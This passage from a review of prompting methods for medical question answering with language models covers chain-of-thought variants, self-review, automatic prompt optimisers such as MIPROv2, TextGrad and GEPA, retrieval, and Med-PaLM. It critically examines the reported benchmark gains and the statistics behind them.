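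One exemplar concerns a large newborn whose left arm moves less than the right after a long labour. In its chain of thought, the long labour suggests a difficult birth, and swelling and a grating feeling over the collarbone suggest a fracture there. The normal hand movements and grasp reflex make nerve damage unlikely. The chain concludes that the collarbone is broken and that pinning the sleeve to the shirt is enough, since such fractures heal quickly in newborns.

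The researchers tested both prompts on Llama 2 in two sizes. For the multiple-choice version, they used all 1,273 MedQA test questions. For the open version, they removed the options from 500 questions and reworded the questions where necessary. Eight final-year medical students then rated whether they agreed with the answer and its reasoning. The researchers also used 25 real cases from practising clinicians.

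| Test | Model | Option-by-option prompt (%) | CLINICR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, accuracy | Llama 2 7B | 41 | 40.6 |
| Multiple choice, accuracy | Llama 2 70B | 52 | 50 |
| Open questions, raters agreed | Llama 2 7B | 56 | 83 |
| Open questions, raters agreed | Llama 2 70B | 84 | 87 |
| Clinicians' cases, raters agreed | Llama 2 7B | 90 | 88 |
| Clinicians' cases, raters agreed | Llama 2 70B | 86 | 82 |

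CLINICR made no difference when the answer options were present, but it made a large difference for the small model when they were absent. Nachane and colleagues conclude that incremental reasoning suits open questions. But the comparison favours CLINICR, because the option-by-option prompt used exemplars for rejecting options, reworded for questions that had none. A plain instruction to think step by step would have been a better baseline. On the clinicians' 25 cases, where each case is worth four percentage points, the option-by-option prompt did as well as CLINICR or slightly better.

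The students' ratings also can't be a measure of accuracy in the usual sense. Llama 2 7B answered only 41% of the questions correctly when the right answer was among the options, yet the students agreed with 83% of its open answers. GPT-4, a far stronger model, got 76% on Savage and colleagues' open questions, which physicians graded against a reference answer. Nachane and colleagues attribute the gap between Llama 2's two scores to the exam's distractors, wrong options meant to mislead. More likely, the students often accepted reasonable answers that didn't match the answer key.

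The study also tried turning open questions back into multiple-choice ones. The model wrote ten different answers with CLINICR, a program removed near-duplicates and kept the four that the model rated most likely, and the model then chose among those four. The students agreed with 81% of the smaller model's answers and 87% of the larger one's, which was no improvement over CLINICR alone. Replacing the last step with a separately trained model that scores answers gave 87% agreement for both sizes, but this requires further training.

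### Sorting the case before the diagnosis

Of the attempts to copy clinical practice, copying how clinicians organise information brought the clearest gain. Sonoda, Kurokawa and colleagues (2024), in *Structured clinical reasoning prompt enhances LLM's diagnostic capabilities*, tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the text of 322 quiz cases from the journal *Radiology*. The baseline prompt had the model work step by step from a list of possible diagnoses to the most likely one. In the two-step version, the model first sorted the case under fixed headings, much like those of a hospital admission note: patient information, present illness, past and family history, social history, medicines and allergies, symptoms, examination findings, vital signs, laboratory results and imaging. It had to write "No information provided" under any empty heading. It then made the diagnosis from both the original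 text and this summary. In a third version, it made the diagnosis from the summary alone.

The model's first diagnosis was correct in 56.5% of cases with the baseline, 60.6% with the two-step prompt and 56.2% with the summary alone. The correct diagnosis was among its top three in 66.5%, 70.5% and 65.5% of cases, respectively.

One case shows how the summary can help. The patient had a recurrent rash, diagnosed as acute neutrophilic dermatosis, followed by neurological symptoms. With the baseline prompt, the model chose neuro-Behçet's disease and left the correct answer, neuro-Sweet disease, off its list. After sorting the case into a summary, it connected the rash to Sweet's syndrome and noted that the patient had none of the mouth or genital ulcers typical of Behçet's, which its baseline answer had not mentioned.

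The gain in first diagnoses is small enough to be uncertain. The two-step prompt corrected 27 of the baseline's errors and introduced 14 new ones, for a net gain of 13 cases. Sonoda and colleagues used McNemar's test, which looks only at the cases where two methods disagree:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(27 - 14)^2}{27 + 14} = \frac{169}{41} \approx 4.1$$

This corresponds to the reported p-value of 0.042. With the usual correction for small counts, the statistic is 12² / 41 ≈ 3.5 and the p-value is about 0.06, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a gain in the top three diagnoses is stronger, with 18 cases corrected and 5 lost.

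Because the summary alone did no better than the baseline, the gain must come from having both texts or from going over the case twice. The prompts also differed in the role they gave the model, which was an experienced radiologist in the summarising step and a hypothetical physician in the baseline. Even so, models working on clinical notes often left out facts or treated old conditions as current, and sorting the facts first should make both mistakes less likely, though this study did not test it on notes.

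Sonoda and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model was more accurate when told that its cases came from a journal quiz, and less accurate when wrongly told that they came from primary care. A doctor would use this information in the same way, because rare diseases are much more likely in a journal quiz than in general practice.

### Prompting a model to correct itself

Clinicians also reconsider their diagnoses, and a prompt can imitate that. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answer step by step. A second prompt then told the model to act as a critical reviewer and check its answer and reasoning for factual errors and flaws in logic. If the model found none, the answer stood. Otherwise it wrote new reasoning and a new answer and reviewed them again, up to ten times.

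| Question set | Model | First answer (%) | After review (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-4o | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 74.8 | 76.0 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| HeadQA | GPT-4o-mini | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o | 70.8 | 69.0 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 69.6 |

Some scores rose and others fell, and none changed by much more than the standard error of a single score. The HeadQA loss is two questions out of 244. More rounds of review did not help, and GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on MedQA went up and down between rounds.

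GPT-4o approved its first answer on more than 85% of the questions in each set. On PubMedQA, 29% of its first answers were wrong, so it approved at least about half of its mistakes, even if every answer it rejected was wrong. Zhan and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, the human habit of looking for support for existing beliefs. The model also has no new source of knowledge when it reviews its answer.

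Medprompt's vote has the same limitation, but its five runs are independent, so the model has no earlier answer to defend. Reordering the options also disrupts at least one source of error. That may be why voting helped nearly every model researchers tried it on, while self-review raised the MedQA score by one point and lowered the PubMedQA score by about two.

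## Searching for prompts automatically

Savage and colleagues developed their diagnostic prompts by hand on 95 questions, and Nori and colleagues also assembled Medprompt's pipeline by hand. Chain-of-thought prompting has no procedure for improving a prompt that works badly. A researcher who gets a poor score with "Let's think step by step" can only try another phrase, as Liévin and colleagues did with 30 phrases.

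Some researchers think that step-by-step prompting disappoints in medicine because nobody has fitted the generic prompt to the task, and that a program can fit it better than a person can. Wu, Koo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoMedPrompt* that different kinds of medical question need different kinds of reasoning, so no single step-by-step prompt suits them all. Prompt optimisation also avoids fine-tuning, which needs computing power that many hospitals lack.

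### The problem in formal terms

Suppose a system with the prompt $P$ turns a question $x$ into an output $f_P(x)$, and a score $S$ compares the output with the reference answer $y$. Prompt optimisation looks for the prompt with the highest average score on $N$ validation questions:

$$P^* = \arg\max_{P} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S\bigl(f_P(x_i),\, y_i\bigr)$$

For multiple-choice questions, $S$ is 1 if the letter is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average is the accuracy. A prompt that gets 36 of 50 questions right scores 0.72. For free text, $S$ could be the share of words the output has in common with a reference. The search improves whatever $S$ measures, even if a clinician would care about something else.

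Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, explain why nobody can solve this exactly. A prompt can be any text, so there are far too many to try. Developers usually reach a model through an interface that returns only text, so they can't calculate which change to the prompt would help. They also tend to have few questions with known answers and a limited budget for running the model. If a system makes several model calls in a row, they also can't tell from the final output's score which call's prompt was at fault.

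In practice, researchers settle for a good prompt rather than the best possible one. They divide their questions into three sets. The search program uses the training questions to find candidate prompts and the validation questions to choose among them, and it has no access to the test questions. Many researchers use DSPy, a software framework in which a developer specifies the inputs and outputs of each model call. An optimiser in DSPy can then change the instruction and the exemplars.

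### MIPROv2

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built an optimiser called MIPRO, and DSPy now includes a later version, MIPROv2. It works in three stages:

1. It runs the system on training questions and keeps the runs whose final output scores well. These become exemplars, a process called bootstrapping, and the program groups them into sets.
2. A language model writes several candidate instructions. To help it, the program supplies a summary of the dataset, a description of the system and some of the exemplars.
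3. The program picks one instruction and one exemplar set and scores the combination on a small random batch of questions. It repeats this many times, and a statistical model learns from the scores which choices tend to do well, so later trials concentrate on those. From time to time, the program scores the combinations with the best averages on the full set. It returns the best of these.

The third stage is a Bayesian search that starts by treating all candidates as equally promising and revises its estimates after each trial. The first stage resembles the way Medprompt fills its store of examples and shares the weakness of checking only the final output.

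Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested MIPRO on seven tasks with Llama 3 8B. On the test questions it clearly beat the other optimisers on four tasks, tied on one and lost on two. One of the losses was on a medical task, deciding from 13 measurements whether a patient has heart disease. The system wrote three clinical opinions step by step and then a final judgement. It scored 26.8% with the starting prompt, which is worse than guessing, and 25.8% after a search over instructions alone. Searching over exemplars alone raised the score to 79.2%, and searching over both raised it to 74.2%. The researchers think the instructions failed because the starting prompt contained no diagnostic criteria and the optimiser couldn't work them out from the data. Across the tasks, searching for exemplars usually helped more than searching for instructions, except where the task had rules that a few examples could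 not convey.

### TextGrad

When developers train a neural network, they calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) imitate this with words in *TextGrad*. Each round consists of a series of calls to a language model:

1. The model answers a question using the current prompt.
2. A second call evaluates the answer.
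3. A third call takes that evaluation and explains how the answer should change.
4. A fourth call takes the prompt, the answer and the criticism of the answer, and explains how the prompt should change.
5. A last call rewrites the prompt to deal with the criticism.

The researchers write the fourth step in the notation of calculus:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prompt}} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\!\left(\text{Prompt},\ \text{Prediction},\ \frac{\partial\,\text{Evaluation}}{\partial\,\text{Prediction}}\right)$$

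The symbol $\nabla_{\text{LLM}}$ stands for a request to a language model, which returns a paragraph of advice. No derivative is calculated, and following the advice is not guaranteed to raise the score.

An example from Wu, Koo and colleagues shows how loose the analogy can be. Llama 3 correctly answered a question about whether the shape of the aortic arch affects the severity of an aortic injury. The criticism was that the answer was accurate but could use "a more comprehensive explanation", yet after the remaining steps the new prompt included an instruction to be concise and leave out unnecessary details.

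### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) also use written feedback in *GEPA*, but their optimiser keeps many prompts alive at once. It starts with one simple prompt and its score on every validation question, and then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget:

1. It picks a prompt from the current pool and runs it on three training questions.
2. For each question, it collects the model's reasoning, the score and an explanation in words, such as an error message or a list of the requirements that the answer missed.
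3. A language model called the reflector reads all this and writes a new instruction. Its own instructions tell it to include any specialised facts that the feedback reveals.
4. The program runs the new prompt on the same three questions. If the score improves, it scores the prompt on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

At the end, it returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

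GEPA differs from simpler searches mainly in how it picks a prompt in the first step. Suppose there are three prompts and four validation questions. Prompt A answers questions 1, 2 and 3 correctly, prompt B answers 3 and 4, and prompt C answers only 1. GEPA discards C because A does at least as well on every question and better on some. It keeps B because B solves question 4 and A does not. The prompts that survive this test form the Pareto set. A has a top score on three questions and B on two, so GEPA picks A with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. A search that always improved the best prompt so far would work only on A and might never make use of whatever lets B solve question 4.

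Agrawal and colleagues tested this choice on four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B. Sampling from the Pareto set raised the average score by 12.4 points over the unoptimised system, and always improving the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points. They also tested the optimisers on GPT-4.1 mini across six non-medical tasks. The average score was 53.0 without optimisation, 58.7 with MIPROv2, 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA.

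### How luck enters the choice

MIPROv2's most thorough setting produces 18 instructions and 18 sets of exemplars. Any instruction can go with any set, so a system with one model call has 18 × 18 = 324 candidate prompts. Suppose that all of them have the same true accuracy of 70%, and that a researcher scores each one on 50 validation questions. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

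or about 6.5 points. Many candidates will therefore score 64% or 76% by chance. If the scores were independent, the best of the 324 would get about 44 of the 50 questions right on average. That is 88%, although the prompt is no better than any of the others.

Real searches are less extreme. MIPROv2 tries only some of the combinations, but even the best of 13 equally good prompts would get about 40 of 50 questions right, or 80%. The prompts are also tested on the same questions, some of which are easy for all of them, so their scores differ less than independent scores would.

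A held-out test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen prompt's accuracy, but it doesn't improve the choice. If one candidate has a true accuracy of 74% and the rest have 70%, one of the rest will often score highest on 50 questions. With 200 questions the standard error falls to 3.2 points, which is still too large to reliably identify a four-point advantage among hundreds of candidates.

MIPRO appears to have overfit on a set of iris measurements. Its prompts scored 98.4% on the training flowers but 88.6% on the test flowers, while the simpler search over exemplars alone scored 95.2% and 94.1%.

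### AutoMedPrompt on exam questions

Wu, Koo and colleagues used TextGrad to optimise Llama 3 70B's system prompt, the general instruction placed before every question. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the criticism. The prompt changed only when a new version beat the best earlier one on 50 validation questions. They used MedQA, PubMedQA and NephSAP, a set of self-assessment questions for kidney specialists.

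| Prompt | PubMedQA (%) | MedQA (%) | NephSAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 71.6 | 75.2 | 61.6 |
| Random exemplars | 76.0 | 75.4 | 58.8 |
| Step-by-step template | 71.4 | 76.4 | 48.0 |
| AutoMedPrompt | 82.6 | 77.7 | 63.8 |

The PubMedQA gain is large, at 33 questions out of 500 over the next best prompt. The other two gains are small, each about one standard error. On MedQA the optimised prompt got about 17 more questions right out of 1,273 than the step-by-step template, and on NephSAP it got 11 more right out of 500 than the zero-shot prompt.

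Wu, Koo and colleagues also report that their method surpasses GPT-4. It beat GPT-4 with Medprompt by three questions on PubMedQA, and plain GPT-4 by one question on NephSAP. On MedQA, GPT-4 scored higher than their method even without Medprompt, at 81.7%.

They acknowledge that 50 validation questions are probably too few to represent the whole dataset. Their rule for accepting a prompt makes this worse, because a new prompt needs only one more correct answer to replace the old one. A mediocre prompt can score well by chance, and better prompts then fail to beat its score. The search often stopped before it had used all the training questions.

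The step-by-step template lowered the NephSAP score by 13.6 points. Wu, Koo and colleagues take this as evidence that a fixed way of reasoning doesn't suit specialised questions. But they took the template from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, and gave it to Llama 3, which was not. In their printed NephSAP example, Llama 3 chose two options when the question allowed one. They also scored ordinary answers by taking the first standalone capital letter from A to E, with some manual checking. A response that discusses the options before choosing can lose marks under that rule, as MedGemma's did, so a prompt can raise the score by making the model state its answer sooner.

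In all three printed examples from the optimised prompts, the model answers in the first sentence and gives any explanation later. The search therefore seems to have moved away from chain-of-thought prompting, at least in those cases, and the gain on PubMedQA can't come from better written steps. The optimised PubMedQA prompt also includes the instruction to "maintain assertiveness", which may have made the model less likely to answer "maybe".

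### Finding errors in medical notes

Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) provide the strongest evidence for prompt optimisation on clinical text, in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*. They used MEDEC, a dataset in which each text is either correct or contains one medical error, such as a wrong diagnosis. The model had to decide whether a text contained an error. One part of the dataset has 597 test texts based on MedQA cases, and the other has 328 real notes from University of Washington hospitals, into which annotators inserted errors.

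The researchers ran GEPA only on the exam-style texts, using 2,189 for training and 574 for validation. The feedback to the reflector included whether the model was right, the faulty sentence, and its correction. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Exam-style texts, original prompt | Exam-style texts, after GEPA | Hospital notes, original prompt | Hospital notes, after GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
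| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 57.6 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.2 | 70.0 | 53.4 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.5 | 67.3 | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 61.5 | 53.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 64.2 | 53.0 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.1 | 52.1 | 51.8 | 50.0 |

Several models gained more on the hospital notes than on the texts GEPA had learned from, which is good evidence that the prompts didn't merely fit the validation texts. A gain of 15 points on 328 notes is also far larger than chance would produce. The two smallest models stayed close to 50% with or without optimisation, so better prompts seem to help only models above some minimum ability.

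On both parts together, GPT-5 scored 66.9% with the original prompt and 78.5% with the optimised one. Two doctors scored 79.6% and 71.6% on the same task. The choice of model still mattered on the hospital notes, where Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.0% with the original prompt, more than GPT-5 did with the optimised one.

Myles and colleagues found that the models reported errors far too often with the original prompt. Qwen3-32B flagged errors in 76.2% of the correct exam-style texts. The optimised prompt for GPT-5 includes instructions to be conservative and not to replace one reasonable option with another. After optimisation, the models raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more real errors. Much of the gain therefore came from setting a threshold for reporting errors, which the original prompt had left open, rather than from better medical reasoning.

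The reflector also wrote medical facts into the prompt. One is that infection of the heart's right-sided valves usually comes from *Staphylococcus aureus*. Another is that painful urination with no organisms visible under the microscope, in a sexually active patient, points to chlamydia, which is also the answer to the MedQA question about the man with the urinary symptoms. GEPA thus adapted the prompt to medicine without a doctor writing any of it, and a doctor can read and correct the result. But the prompt calls for one line with no explanation instead of written steps, and GPT-5 reasons before it answers in any case.

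### Answering from patient records

ArchEHR-QA is a yearly competition in which systems answer patients' questions from excerpts of their hospital records. In 2025, answers could have at most 75 words and had to cite the numbered sentences that supported them. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Reddy, Majeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second. It used GPT-4.1 in two stages, first to choose the essential sentences from the record and then to write the answer from them. The team ran MIPROv2 separately on each stage, using the 20 development cases released by the organisers. In the first stage, the system also ran the model five times and kept only the sentences it chose at least three times.

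On 100 hidden test cases, the system scored 51.5, and the winner scored 53.7. The same model scored 30.7 with a short instruction and 41.9 with two hand-picked exemplars. The official score averages one measure for the choice of evidence and another for the text of the answer. For evidence, the measure is

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

where $p$ (precision) is the share of the cited sentences that experts had marked as essential, and $r$ (recall) is the share of the essential sentences that the system cited. The optimised system had $p = 55.4$ and $r = 63.8$, which gives 7,069 / 119.2 ≈ 59.3. With the short instruction, precision was higher, at 71.6, but recall was only 21.9, so $F_1$ was 33.6.

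The unoptimised model had cited too few sentences, and the search made it cite more. As with error detection, the prompt changed how readily the model gave a positive answer, but in the opposite direction. It is uncertain how much of this change came from the search, because Reddy and colleagues didn't test the five-run vote separately.

The second half of the score shows the risk of optimising for a formula. It averages six measures of the answer's text, several of which count words shared with a reference answer. The search for the second stage optimised for these same measures, as well as for keeping to the word limit and citation format. The system scored higher than the winner on SARI, a measure designed for simplified text (73.1 against 36.7), but lower on AlignScore, which measures whether a text agrees with its source (67.3 against 92.4). Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some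 of the measures can reward similar wording over similar meaning.

The same group entered in 2026, when the competition had four tasks. Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues (2026) report in *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* that they came fourth in rewriting the patient's question as a clinician would, first in choosing the evidence, fourth in writing the answer, and seventh in matching each sentence of an answer to its evidence. Their average rank was the second best among teams that entered all four. They led in choosing evidence by half a point on 47 test cases. They didn't run their system with unoptimised prompts, so the rankings show that the whole system was competitive but not how much the prompt search contributed.

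MIPROv2 started from prompts that were already detailed. For the rewriting task, the team had listed question patterns that score well, such as "Why was [X] recommended to him/her?". People still did a good deal of the prompt design, some of it aimed at the scoring rules.

### Adding steps and searching for a prompt

None of these experiments separates the effect of written steps from the effect of the search, but *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* does. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) started from HELM, a public benchmarking framework that usually tests each model with one fixed prompt, and ran six models on seven sets of questions. They compared HELM's own prompt with a DSPy prompt without steps, the same prompt with steps, and two optimised versions of the prompt with steps, one produced by random search over exemplars and the other by MIPROv2.

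The overall average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the DSPy prompt without reasoning steps, 66.2% with steps, and 66.3% with the optimisers. Adding steps raised the average by almost 5 points, and the automatic search added only 0.1 more.

Four of the sets are medical: MedCalc-Bench, which tests calculation; MEDEC; HeadQA; and MedBullets, which has questions in the style of the American licensing exam. The following percentages are averages of the published scores for the six models.

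| Question set | No steps | Steps | Steps and exemplar search | Steps and MIPROv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCalc-Bench | 18.0 | 27.6 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| MEDEC | 58.2 | 60.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 |
| HeadQA | 85.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| MedBullets | 65.0 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 68.8 |

Steps helped on all four sets, and most on calculation, as the results of Khandekar and colleagues would suggest. The search changed each average by about one point or less. Aali and colleagues also ran two models on MedCalc-Bench with optimised prompts that left out the steps, and optimisation did not make up for their absence. Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% across the prompts without steps and 21.7% across those with them, while GPT-4o averaged 19.9% and 26.8%.

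This seems to conflict with the large gains that Myles and colleagues found, since the 597 MEDEC texts in HELM appear to be the same exam-style ones. But Aali and colleagues gave MIPROv2 13 trials, scored candidates on at most 100 validation questions, and used no more than three exemplars, whereas GEPA had 574 validation texts and received the correction for every error. Three solved texts also can't show a model how often to flag an error, while one sentence of instruction can. The models were different too, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered most.

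Aali and colleagues ran GEPA on only one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which is general rather than medical. GEPA's prompt beat HELM's for five of the six models. Plain step-by-step prompting beat GEPA for four of the six and averaged 72.3%, against 69.6% for GEPA. The change of optimiser alone therefore doesn't explain the MEDEC results, and the detailed feedback probably matters more.

The clearest failure of a search is on the same set. Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% with plain steps and 56.5% with the prompt that MIPROv2 chose. MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions, and a score on that many questions has a standard error of about 8 points.

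Two features of the HELM study may have made the search look weaker than it is. The researchers limited outputs to fewer than 200 tokens, which leaves little room for a long chain of thought. They also ran each optimiser only once, so another run might have found a better or worse prompt.

### Cost and transfer to other models

The search itself is cheap. Aali and colleagues paid less than $10 for their most expensive optimisation run. Agrawal and colleagues paid $86 for GEPA and $76 for MIPROv2 to optimise prompts for six tasks with GPT-4.1 mini. GEPA uses most of its runs for validation because it scores every prompt it accepts on the full validation set. On a task with 300 validation questions, its limit of 6,871 runs would cover at most 22 full validations.

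Zhou and Cheng (2026) try to reduce this expense in *Explore More, Validate Less*. Their program builds a pool of 100 prompts, testing each on only a few training questions, and then scores 20 of them on the full validation set. The program improved on the starting prompt by up to 11.2 points. When a small neural network chose the 20, the result beat the starting prompt in all ten comparisons across models and question sets, but neither the network nor a random choice was consistently better.

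Using a prompt takes more computation than searching for it, because the system sends the prompt with every question. In the HELM study, a step-by-step prompt added 164 tokens to HELM's baseline prompt, and a MIPROv2 prompt added 1,816, mostly for exemplars. GEPA writes instructions without exemplars, and its prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's. Voting and checking add more computation, and the 2026 ArchEHR-QA system makes roughly 50 to 60 model calls for one patient's case.

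A hospital might want to search for a prompt on one model and use it with another. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to optimise prompts for Qwen3 8B, then gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 when GEPA optimised for GPT-4.1 mini directly and 5.6 when MIPROv2 did. The gain was almost 28 points on a task that involves searching Wikipedia, but only about 1 point on one of the mathematics sets.

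Medical evidence on this is more limited. Myles and colleagues showed that prompts carry over from exam-style texts to hospital notes, but they optimised a new prompt for each model. They also found that using a Qwen3 model as its own reflector often worked about as well as using GPT-5. A hospital could therefore run the whole search on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere.

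## Retrieval, fine-tuning and models trained to reason

Rewording a prompt supplies little knowledge that a model lacks, so some researchers think it is the wrong way to adapt a model to medicine. Retrieval adds medical text to the model's input, fine-tuning changes its parameters with medical examples, and reinforcement learning trains it to reason before it answers. The results on medical calculation support this view, since GLM-4.6V gained far more from seeing the right formula than from instructions on how to work through the case.

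### Fetching medical text

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question and puts them in the prompt before the question. The model's parameters don't change, so a hospital can update the system by replacing a document. Medprompt retrieves solved questions in the same way. Liévin and colleagues tried adding passages from Wikipedia to the prompt in 2022.

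Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, tested retrieval on ten question sets with five open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. They searched PubMed abstracts, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and patients' questions to doctors on a health website. Each search returned five passages.

They also compared four ways of searching. One of them, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Another, MedCPT, compares embeddings and learned from the search logs of PubMed. A hybrid method combines the ranks $r$ that these two give a passage $d$:

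$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{BM25}}(d)} + \frac{1}{60 + r_{\text{MedCPT}}(d)}$$

A passage that BM25 and MedCPT both rank third scores 2/63 ≈ 0.0317, higher than one that BM25 ranks first and MedCPT ranks tenth, which scores 1/61 + 1/70 ≈ 0.0307. The choice of search method rarely changed accuracy by more than a point or two.

The table gives average accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU. The last column shows the worst and best of the four collections.

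| Model | No retrieval (%) | With retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7 | 68.6 to 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8 | 77.3 to 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 to 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4 | 82.3 to 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.0 to 84.9 |

Retrieval from every collection lowered the scores of the three small models and barely helped the large ones. Xiong and colleagues had earlier found that retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18% over chain-of-thought prompting, but on older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

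The scores without retrieval look too high, however. Qwen2.5-7B got 83.7% on MedQA here, while Zhan and colleagues measured 57.1% for the same model with step-by-step prompting. A change of prompt is very unlikely to produce a 27-point difference, so the scoring was probably too generous. That makes the differences between conditions less certain too.

A smaller experiment separates the quality of the search from the model's use of the results. Nourbakhsh and colleagues took 100 PubMedQA questions, withheld the abstracts, and kept only questions for which another language model judged that every search method had found enough information to answer. With passages from BM25, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 41% to 66% and Llama 3.1 8B from 41% to 58%. Qwen2.5-72B did not improve even with the evidence in its prompt, going from 38% to 35%, a drop within chance on 100 questions.

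The researchers then mixed 20 unrelated documents into the same passages. Every model scored lower than it had without retrieval, and Llama 3.1 70B dropped from 66% to 26%, worse than guessing at random among yes, no and maybe. Real searches often return unrelated passages, especially when the collection doesn't contain the answer.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) reports 80,482 annotations by eighteen medical experts on 800 responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, half of them written with retrieval. The researchers then rewrote the search queries and filtered the retrieved passages with a filter trained on the annotations. In a blinded comparison on 40 dermatology cases, clinicians rated the improved system's top three diagnoses somewhat higher, though 40 cases are too few to rule out chance.

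### Evidence that separates the options

A passage can be relevant to a question and still not help to answer it. For the runner with rib pain, a textbook page on the muscles of the chest may mention several of the options. The fact that only pectoralis minor originates from the third to fifth ribs rules out the others. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions by Discrimination*, call this differential evidence. If $s(e, o)$ is the degree to which a piece of evidence $e$ supports an option $o$, then differential evidence for option $o_i$ satisfies

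$$s(e, o_i) > s(e, o_k) \quad \text{for every } k \neq i$$

Their program doesn't calculate $s$. It approximates the idea with a language model, GPT-5 mini, and a set of textbooks:

1. GPT-5 mini reads the case and the question without the options and picks out the decisive findings, such as ringing in the ears when the question asks which drug caused it.
2. GPT-5 mini reads the options without the case and lists other names for each.
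3. The program searches the textbooks for passages that mention both a finding and an option, and keeps at most one for each pair.
4. GPT-5 mini receives the findings, the question, the options and the passages, and writes a short statement for each option about what distinguishes it.
5. A different model, the one under test, receives the full question with these statements and answers it.

The table gives average accuracy for five open models on the five-option version of MedQA, MedBullets, and MedXpertQA, a set of much harder specialist questions.

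| Prompt | MedQA (%) | MedBullets (%) | MedXpertQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 63.4 | 50.1 | 16.0 |
| Steps | 71.6 | 55.7 | 17.9 |
| Steps and raw passages | 66.4 | 49.3 | 18.1 |
| Steps and differential evidence | 75.5 | 61.2 | 20.4 |

Raw passages cancelled most of the gain from the written steps on MedQA and all of it on MedBullets. Statements made from those passages added another four to six points on the same sets. The statements were also much shorter, averaging 109 words on MedQA against 677 for the passages.

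It is less clear that the gains came from retrieval. GPT-5 mini may have passed on its own knowledge to weaker models. The textbook search found nothing for 250 of the 1,273 MedQA questions, in which case GPT-5 mini could write from memory. Models that saw only the statements, without the question or the options, still chose the right answer 41% of the time, twice the rate of guessing.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether just any text from GPT-5 mini would help. General background notes raised direct answering on MedQA from 63.4% to 64.7%, while differential evidence raised it to 71.3%. But GPT-5 mini wrote the general notes without the textbook passages and without the instruction to distinguish the options, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two mattered. Testing notes written with the instruction but without the passages would have separated their effects.

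### Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2

The best-known attempts to train a model for medicine came from Google. In 2022, Singhal and colleagues made Med-PaLM from Flan-PaLM, a general model with 540 billion parameters, by instruction prompt tuning. This method learns a short sequence of vectors that goes before every question, where the words of a prompt would go, and leaves the original model's parameters unchanged. Med-PaLM was therefore closer to Flan-PaLM with a prompt written by an algorithm than to a retrained model, although clinicians helped prepare the examples it learned from.

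For Med-PaLM 2, in 2023, the team fine-tuned a newer model, PaLM 2, on medical questions and answers. It reached 86.5% on MedQA, the score that Medprompt later beat. Even so, Google didn't rely on training alone. On multiple-choice questions the team used a procedure called ensemble refinement:

1. The model writes 11 chains of thought for the question, each with an answer.
2. The model receives the question again together with all 11 drafts and writes a new chain and answer. It does this 33 times.
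3. The most frequent of the 33 answers wins.

In ordinary ensembling, a program counts the answers and ignores the chains of thought, whereas Med-PaLM 2 can also use a fact that appears in only one draft. This takes 44 model calls per question, or 56,012 for the whole MedQA test, compared with five per question and 6,365 in all for Medprompt. Comparing the two therefore doesn't separate the effect of training from that of prompting, because Med-PaLM 2 used both and also used more computation to answer.

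### Prompting and low-cost training compared

Few hospitals can afford to retrain a large model, so recent studies mostly use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the model's tables of parameters alone and learns a small correction to them. If $W$ is a table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted model uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

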